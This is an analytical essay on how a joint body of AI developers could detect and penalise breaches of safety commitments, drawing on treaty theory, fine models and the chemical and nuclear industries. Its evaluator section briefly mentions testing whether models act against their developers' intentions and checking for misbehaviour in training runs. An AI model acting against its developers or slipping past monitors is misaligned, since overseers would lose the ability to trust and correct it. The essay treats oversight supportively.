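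Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. They agree to cut tariffs, and if either cheats, both return to high tariffs for a time. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, although the states in the model are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95.

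The historical evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues point out that most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in nuclear weapons around the end of the Cold War with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have built without the agreements. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

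Chayes and Chayes give one of the best examples that supports their opponents' argument. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Chayes and Chayes explain why members break the agreements they have, while Downs and colleagues ask what members would need to comply with a more demanding one. Both questions matter in the case of oil pollution. For more than twenty years, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. A later rule required separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

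### Small agreements and shallow ones

Enforcement is especially hard when no outside authority can punish a member for leaving. Barrett modelled such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource. One of his models also excludes any threatened punishment that the members would renegotiate because they would rather forgive the offender than carry it out.

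A simplified example shows why such agreements tend to be small or shallow. Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that tests its models thoroughly loses 2.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1 through fewer accidents. No developer tests alone, since it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If three agree to test, each gains 3 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 2.5 to gain 2, so they would stop testing and the leaver would get nothing. All three therefore stay.

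If a fourth joins, each member comes out 1.5 ahead. But any member can then leave and get a benefit of 3 without testing, because the other three will continue. The agreement therefore stays at three members, even though each of the ten would be 7.5 ahead if they all tested. An agreement among all ten is stable only when each has little to gain from it. If the cost rises to 9.5, for example, all ten stay because the agreement collapses if anyone leaves, but each gains only 0.5.

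This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and three or four of them may account for much of the danger. But it suggests that the planned Standards Authority shouldn't measure its success by its number of members. Downs and colleagues likewise suggest that a smaller group may sometimes be able to set and enforce a stricter standard.

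### Testing standards compared with a limit on pace

A body that sets only testing standards could easily be shallow. The three companies planning the Standards Authority already give some models to outside testers. If its standard describes what they do now, they will comply perfectly and nothing will change. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a testing body works, as it was with the whalers' quotas. To judge such a body, outsiders would need to compare each member's testing with what it did before it joined, and check whether the tests find real dangers.

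Chayes and Chayes's explanations probably apply to many breaches of a testing standard. A small developer may lack the secure computers or specialists that the tests require, and an honest one may misunderstand which models the standard covers. Lending testers to such a developer would make more sense than expelling it, which would only leave another developer outside the body.

Incapacity is a much weaker excuse for breaking a limit on pace, because any developer can wait, but ambiguity remains a problem. Amodei proposes a wait before a new model may help develop its successor. During that wait, engineers could use the model for ordinary programming, and some of that code would end up in the system that trains the successor. The members would have to decide whether this counts as helping. Chayes and Chayes warn that more detailed rules also create more loopholes.

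The argument by Downs and colleagues applies most strongly to pace, where a meaningful limit would make developers give up something they badly want. If they usually take two months to prepare a new model for internal use, a 60-day wait will barely slow them down and they will probably all comply. A limit that did slow them down would need much stronger enforcement. World trade rules developed in this way. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, a state could block a ruling against it. When states agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it. AI developers could begin with testing and add a limit on pace later, but they would have to strengthen the penalties at the same time and agree on them before anyone knew who would be penalized first.

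## How a joint body can find out that a member has broken its commitment

A joint body can penalize only the breaches it finds, and breaches are much easier to find when members word the commitment so that others can check it. A checkable commitment covers an act that others can observe and that leaves a record, sets a threshold for how much is enough, and gives someone other than the member the right to inspect the record. A promise of "adequate testing" meets none of these conditions, but a member could instead promise to give outside testers thirty days with each new model, log the dates and open the log to inspectors.

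Few existing safety promises are this precise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but wrote in a personal capacity, does want third parties to do this work. If she is right, a joint body should probably specify what members must claim before it hires anyone to check it.

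### Four sample commitments

Anyone can check whether a member has published a safety framework by the date it promised, which is how outsiders knew that Mistral had missed its deadline. Checking whether a member follows its framework is much harder. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real". The two documents needn't conflict, but a joint body should specify which one it will hold a member to.

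A joint body can also check a promise to run a specified test before release if its members agree on the details. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate must meet specified alignment standards before its developer continues. Members would have to fix the version of the test, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, since each can change the score. They would also need proof that the developer tested the model it released. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which an inspector could compare with the fingerprint of the released model. Even a small update changes the fingerprint, so the rule would have to define which updates require a new test.

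If members promise to report incidents within fifteen days, a joint body can easily spot a late report but not a missing one. If the fifteen days begin when a member discovers the incident, a member that monitors its models badly also gets more time to report, as OpenAI would have after the break-in at Hugging Face. The commitment therefore also needs to require members to monitor their models and keep logs that someone else can inspect.

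A limit on the rate of capability improvement is the hardest of the four to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the members had agreed on a limit of 1.5 times the earlier rate, the central estimate would indicate a clear breach, but the bottom of the interval would indicate compliance. The evidence also has to include models the public never sees, because adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

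Members could instead limit the inputs to AI progress. Holland & Knight list the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on computing power, or a 60-day wait before a new model helps build its successor, would leave dated records. But to get a rule they can check, members would have to accept one that doesn't cover exactly what worries them. A developer that found a better training method, for example, could stay under the cap and still improve its models faster than the members intended.

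### Reports, audits, insiders and rivals

The easiest source of information is the member itself. Self-reports can arrive on the day of a release, and they draw on records that no outsider has. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, but also finds that existing reports often reveal things that embarrass the labs. Self-reports are still useful because they put the member's account on record. If an inspector later finds that the account was false, the joint body can treat the false statement as a separate breach.

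Incident reports are narrower, covering what went wrong in a particular case, and can arrive within days. They miss whatever the member failed to notice or considered too minor to report. Victims such as Hugging Face can report some of what is missing, so a joint body should accept reports from companies that don't belong to it.

An external auditor can compare a member's claims with its records, but is slower and may miss what happens between visits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, just over sixteen weeks earlier. In the testing example, members who expected the race to end soon could tolerate a delay of only one or two quarters in detecting a breach, so a single audit might take up half of that time or more.

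Whistleblowers can reveal intent. An engineer may know that a manager chose to send testers the weaker version of a model, while an auditor would see only that the wrong version arrived. But a whistleblower may come forward the next day or years later, and an employee who sees one part of a project may misunderstand the rest. Employees also have to believe that they can speak safely. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi warns in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this may discourage others, whether or not the dismissals were justified. METR has proposed that evaluators be allowed to interview staff in private, which would let employees answer questions without making a public accusation.

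Rivals have the skill to test one another's models and a strong motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and a similar exchange could fit into the weeks before a release. But a rival that tests a finished model learns little about how the developer trained it or uses it internally. The rival also finds out how capable the model is, and it gains if customers believe the model is dangerous. Nuclear plants inspect one another too, but they compete much less directly. A joint body could reasonably open an investigation based on a rival's results but shouldn't treat them as proof.

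### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator could find some breaches much sooner than a visiting auditor because it would see decisions as the company makes them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside teams, whose job would include checking that the company kept its safety commitments. Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. As Holland & Knight note, each competitor can admit evaluators without coordinating with the others, which avoids much of the legal difficulty of a joint limit on the pace of development.

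Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

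OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used stayed in the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

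On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow review; needs approval to publish |
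| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Testing models and safeguards | Early stage; more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader review of monitoring is under discussion |
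| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which each signatory is to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. thezvi finds that plausible but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission matters most for a joint body, because an evaluator could do any of these tasks well without learning whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

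OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and the terms have improved since the summer. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls that in his last week auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised them much more.

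### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is no real check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and only has authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

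Another evaluator, Accenture, has commercial ties to Anthropic that may be a bigger problem. The two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership was announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. If Accenture embarrassed Anthropic, it could lose much more than its evaluation work.

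Anthropic and Accenture announced that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the purpose as building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as AI safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* misreports the deal as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over that period. Anthropic does fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, so some of its billion may go to Accenture, but neither company presents the sum as a fee. The same article alleges that METR gets money from a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. Given the article's error about Accenture, that claim needs confirmation from METR's own accounts.

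METR's defenders can point out that it has no fee to lose, because non-profits in Anthropic's scheme use their own funds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence behind its main findings, and disagreed with the company about a safety threshold. This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it might lose its access over a finding. Expertise is also scarce, so a rule against all social ties would probably exclude many people who can do the work.

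The number of evaluators is harder to defend. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will struggle even to keep up with its documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners over their findings, and Krell notes that large banks get whole teams.

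A joint body could provide some of this protection by assigning evaluators to members, rotating them every year or two, and paying them from a levy on all members. A member could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as the evaluator's planned move to a rival, but couldn't dismiss one. Anthropic wants the money for evaluations to come from governments or pooled funds in the long term. No member could reward its own evaluator for leniency, though members might still collectively prefer lenient evaluators.

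### Trade secrets and security

CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. They also worry that evaluators might take what they learn to a competitor. These concerns are reasonable because a detailed description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and a training method worth months of progress would be valuable to every other member of a joint body.

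An evaluator often needs the secret information to establish a breach. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power as an example of commercially sensitive information, yet nobody could check a cap on computing power without seeing how much a member used. Anthropic explained that its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information that could speed up other developers. As a result, the public could read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

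A joint body could have examiners, rather than competing members, read the evidence. The examiners would read a member's full report on secure computers at that member's offices, and the other members would learn only whether it had complied. Examiners would agree not to work for another member for a year or two after they left. The members could also agree in advance on which categories of information they may redact from the published version of a report. If a member withheld something the examiners needed, the examiners should report that they couldn't confirm compliance, because reporting "no breach found" would reward the member for hiding evidence.

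### Deciding that a breach occurred

Even evaluators with good access may disagree with a company about what the evidence means. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. After reading METR's larger assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody had to settle the disagreement, because no joint rule depended on it. If crossing the threshold had required Anthropic to pause, someone would have had to decide whether a company that continued was defecting or had interpreted the evidence differently.

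False alarms are another reason to have a procedure. Suppose a body carries out 1,000 checks, and 50 of them involve a real breach. Each check detects 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of compliant members. The body will flag 45 real breaches and about 48 innocent members, so more than half of its accusations will be false. If a second team checks every flagged case with the same accuracy, about 41 real breaches and two false alarms will remain. The second check is this useful only if the two teams make their mistakes independently, which they won't if both rely on the same incomplete records.

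A workable procedure might start with a complaint from an evaluator, an employee or another member. The body's staff would tell the accused member to preserve its records and give it ten days to answer, while a second team checked the evidence. A panel with no employees from any member would decide whether a breach was more likely than not, publish its reasons and allow one appeal. It should distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate breaches and be able to find that the evidence is insufficient. Members could also ask the panel for a ruling in advance. For example, a developer that had automated its tests could ask whether four days of testing still counted as compliance before its rivals accused it of cheating.

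The procedure must also be quick. If an audit takes sixteen weeks and the panel another ten, the other members learn of the breach after two quarters, the longest delay the testing agreement could survive when members expected the race to end soon. The body could warn them as soon as it receives a complaint, but they might then abandon their own commitments over a false alarm. A sensible compromise would be to tell them once the second team has confirmed the evidence, while the panel is still deciding.

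## Penalties, and how they worked in chemicals, nuclear power and brokerage

Once a panel has found that a member broke a commitment, the joint body needs a penalty that outweighs the member's gain. Because a private body can't imprison anyone or seize property, it can only take what the member agreed to put at risk when it joined, or refer the case to someone with more power.

### What a private body can do to a member

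Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose. The body publishes its finding so that customers, recruits and investors can react, though they may react little, as they did when Mistral missed its deadline. The body can instead tell only the other members, which embarrasses executives in front of people they know.

A body can also withdraw a benefit that it gives only to members. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) describes voluntary environmental programmes as clubs built on such a benefit. Members gain a better reputation, which any number of firms can enjoy at once but the club can deny to outsiders. A safety certificate for AI developers would work the same way if customers knew what it meant and cared about it.

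The benefit of joining has to be large if the rules are demanding. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash examined voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had little to offer businesses that joined. They predicted that participation would stay low in all but the most inconsequential programmes.

Members can agree by contract to pay fines. Since a member may refuse to pay, the body could ask each one to leave a deposit with a bank when it joins. A member that broke the rules would then forfeit some of the deposit and would have to sue to get the money back.

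Harsher penalties include suspension and expulsion, which competition law may treat as a boycott by rivals. The body can also refer the case to a regulator. A referral takes little effort and can do the member serious harm, but only if a law covers what the member did. A regulator can't do much about a broken private promise that the law didn't require the member to keep.

### Expelling a leading member

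Suppose a body with five members expels one that has 3% of the market. The body loses very little by withdrawing that member's certificate. If it expels the market leader instead, most of the leader's customers will probably stay, because they chose the leader for its models. The leader will no longer have to wait for outside testers, but the four remaining members will. The body also loses the leader's fees, accident reports and engineers, and its certificate means less without the best-known developer.

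The expelled leader also becomes an outsider that takes business from the members. In the testing example, this could cut the longest detection lag that patient members tolerate from six quarters to four. Expelling one cheat could therefore lead others to cheat. The leader can foresee this, so it may not take the threat of expulsion seriously.

Suspension is easier to threaten. The body could take away the leader's vote and refuse to certify its next model, while still requiring the leader to test its models and report accidents. But the leader could resign. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations depend on members' dues and that a member under pressure to improve may quit.

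### How large a fine has to be

In the testing example, a member earns R = 3 in a quarter when it complies and T = 5 when it secretly skips the tests. Suppose it cheats every quarter until the body catches it, then pays a fine F the next quarter and complies from then on. The body catches it with probability q in each quarter it cheats. The other members comply throughout, so the fine is the only deterrent. As before, δ is the discount factor.

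Let C be the value of always complying and B the value of cheating until the body notices. Then

B = T + δ[q(C − F) + (1 − q)B].

The member earns T now. By next quarter, either the body has caught it, so that it pays F and complies, or it is still cheating and in the same position as before. We can write the value of complying in the same form:

C = R + δ[qC + (1 − q)C].

Subtracting C from B gives

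B − C = (T − R − δqF) / [1 − δ(1 − q)].

The denominator is positive, so cheating doesn't pay if

F ≥ (T − R)/(δq).

If the gain from cheating is 2 a quarter, δ is 0.9 and q is 0.25, the fine must be at least 2/0.225, or about 8.9. That is almost what a member earns by complying for three quarters. With a one-in-four chance of detection each quarter, a breach lasts four quarters on average and brings in 8. The fine must recover this amount, plus a little more because the member pays it later.

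| Case | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| Original example (T − R = 2, δ = 0.9, q = 0.25) | 8.9 |
| More inspection (q = 0.5) | 4.4 |
| Less inspection (q = 0.1) | 22.2 |
| Members expect the race to end soon (δ = 0.72) | 11.1 |
| Breach also improves the chance of a prize (T = 7) | 17.8 |

If skipping the tests were worth $500 million a quarter to a large developer, the fine in the original example would have to be about $2.2 billion. More inspection may be a cheaper way to deter the developer equally well.

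If the body wrongly fines an honest member in 5% of quarters, honesty offers less protection against fines, so the smallest fine that deters cheating rises from 8.9 to 11.1. An honest member would then expect to lose 0.5 a quarter to wrongful fines, a sixth of what it earns by complying, and might reasonably decline to join.

### Whether the member would pay

Courts may refuse to enforce a fine of this size. American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but reject it if it is a penalty meant to frighten someone into keeping the contract. The formula produces a penalty because it depends on the cheat's gain and the chance that the body catches it, rather than on the other members' losses. English courts have been more tolerant since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court allowed such sums unless they are out of all proportion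 to a legitimate interest in having the contract kept.

A fine that grew with the length of the breach might be easier to defend. If inspectors could tell from a member's records how long it had cheated, the body could charge about 2.9 for each quarter instead of a flat 8.9. But inspectors would have to keep checking old records, since a member could otherwise cheat once, stop and probably get away with it.

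Even if the fine is lawful, a member can leave rather than pay it. Suppose members receive a benefit worth b each quarter that outsiders don't get. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10b if it leaves for good, so it will pay a fine of 8.9 only if b is at least 0.89. With a discount factor of 0.72, the fine has to be 11.1, but a member that leaves loses only about 3.6b. For it to stay and pay, b would have to be about 3.1, which is more than the member's entire income from compliance in the example.

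Fines that depend on a member's wish to stay are therefore weak when members expect the race to end soon. A deposit works better then because the body doesn't have to collect anything. A court might treat the forfeited deposit as a penalty too, but the member would have to bring the case. But a developer short of cash might be unable to afford the deposit, and it may also be the developer most tempted to cheat.

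### Ostrom's case for starting small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a very different view of penalties from the one the formula suggests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In the ones that lasted, people usually punished a first offence lightly and serious or repeated offences more harshly, a practice she calls graduated sanctions. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest could demand cash and sake on the spot.

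Ostrom argues that a small penalty can be enough because it reminds the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. Most people in her cases were willing to follow the rules as long as their neighbours did. A heavy fine on somebody who broke a rule in an emergency might have made that person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

Ostrom's reasoning suits an assurance game, in which members want to comply if the others do, but it suits a prisoner's dilemma less well. If the first fine in the testing example were 2 instead of 8.9, a member that cared only about its own payoff would cheat until the body first caught it. The villagers she studied also had to live beside one another for the rest of their lives, whereas a developer may expect the next two releases to decide the race.

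A joint body can use both approaches if it treats honest mistakes and deliberate deception differently. It might answer a late accident report with a private warning and a new deadline, and impose the full fine the first time a member deliberately gives testers the wrong model. After any breach, it could inspect the member more often and charge the member for the visits. If the more frequent inspections raised the chance of detection from 25% to 50% a quarter, a fine of 4.4 would be enough to deter a repeat.

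### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with hardly any penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that required all the association's members to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

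The codes specified what kinds of programme firms had to run but set no levels of pollution. A firm had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but chose its own targets. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it could in theory have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but hadn't done so.

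In 2000, King and Lenox published a study of whether shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice could make a programme such as Responsible Care work without explicit penalties. They used a federal inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

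King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the inventory includes both war gases and food colouring and simply adding up pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. A firm counted as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

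Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with one another, but not when their model also allowed for lasting differences between firms. The second estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster.

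The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, so the acceleration came from the other firms. The programme may have had this unintended effect by drawing critics' attention to firms that stayed out.

The codes covered more than toxic emissions. Nash describes a separate study of 16 medium-sized firms, which found that nearly all of them had become more involved with their local communities and demanded more from their distributors. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms. But it would have been misleading to judge the programme by its members' 50% fall in emissions without comparing them with firms outside it.

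### Who joined and why they stayed

Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, mainly made chemicals, had well-known names, or polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could say that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders found it hard to tell which members had really changed.

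A programme has an adverse selection problem when it attracts the firms it least wants as representatives. A 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes by Lenox and Nash suggests that a believable threat of expulsion helps to prevent this. For AI, the danger is that a careless developer would join a joint body because it needed the certificate most, and careful members would then share a reputation with it.

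Careful firms stayed in Responsible Care despite the free riding. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* tested whether firms stayed for benefits that only members received or because they feared the programme would collapse without them. The evidence favoured the second explanation. A firm as large as DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain from the programme even while others contributed little. Similarly, one or two leading AI developers might sustain a joint body for years, but this wouldn't show that the other members were complying.

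### What certification changed

The chemical association gradually became stricter. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and began giving a board committee the names of firms that were behind. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Members could also choose to have a team of industry managers and outsiders verify their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked whether a firm had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan worked. The firm owned the report and decided who could read it.

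When journalists asked about King and Lenox's findings in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes, and cited a modernized management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required third-party certification for Responsible Care as a whole, which was close to what King and Lenox had recommended.

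Third-party certification doesn't seem to have reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no statistically significant effect.

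Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect, or helped with matters that neither study measured. The most likely explanation for these results is that the rules set no limit on pollution, so checking that a firm had a proper management system gave it little reason to pollute less. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because an auditor could confirm that a developer has all the required controls without establishing that its models are safe enough to release.

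King later gave a more favourable account. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. He also explains that in more effective programmes, campaign groups or the threat of regulation discipline members, impartial outsiders often check compliance, and members have a forum in which to change the rules. The studies of certification suggest that outside checks are of limited use without this discipline.

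Today nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association also reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without a comparison with other firms, the figure doesn't show what Responsible Care contributed.

Outsiders have sometimes asked the association to expel members. In 2012, after a newspaper investigation, 21 state lawmakers asked it either to expel certain companies whose practices they considered unethical or to account for their conduct (Painting & Coating Industry, *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics*, 2012). A joint body of AI developers that publicly vouches for its members should expect similar demands when some of them act irresponsibly.

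### The distributors that did expel members

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other firms, had a programme with real penalties. Their association suspended several members that missed its first deadline for self-assessments in 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 the association terminated three memberships because the firms refused an outside check of their written policies. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it terminated nine more. By April 2000 the auditors had completed over 120 visits and told three firms to fix their systems and pay for another check.

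The distributors differed from the manufacturers in having customers and suppliers to satisfy, not in being more virtuous. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. A single audit that every manufacturer accepted was therefore valuable to distributors, which otherwise had to undergo a separate one for each supplier. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with.

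AI developers also depend on big business customers. If banks, hospitals and cloud companies bought only from developers with a safety certificate, the joint body could threaten to withdraw the certificate and wouldn't need to fine anyone. But each customer would have to make that choice independently, and many might keep using the best model even if its developer had no certificate. The distributors' association also never published the names of the firms it removed, so the public couldn't avoid them. A body that certifies AI developers should publish the names of those that lose their certificates.

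### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry combined peer pressure with a regulator that could close a plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

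INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual meeting it tells the utilities' chief executives how their plants compare, so executives whose plants have poor ratings must face their peers. The public doesn't see the ratings. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group, partly so that utilities would keep providing such information voluntarily.

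Bad ratings also cost utilities money, because the mutual insurance company they own takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The company also requires them to belong to INPO. This gives INPO a strong benefit to offer only its members, since a utility could hardly run a reactor without insurance. Members also have money at stake in each other's safety, because the company pays claims from their premiums.

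Peer pressure failed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticized the plant's management for years, but according to Rees, the company that ran it didn't respond adequately. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate and blamed its senior managers. Within months the chairman and the president had left. The plant didn't restart until 1989.

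INPO had identified the problem, but its criticism had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day it stayed closed. King and Lenox note that INPO has also deliberately used the regulator, twice giving the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown after an inspection. Rees described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom needed to involve the commission because every utility knew that it could.

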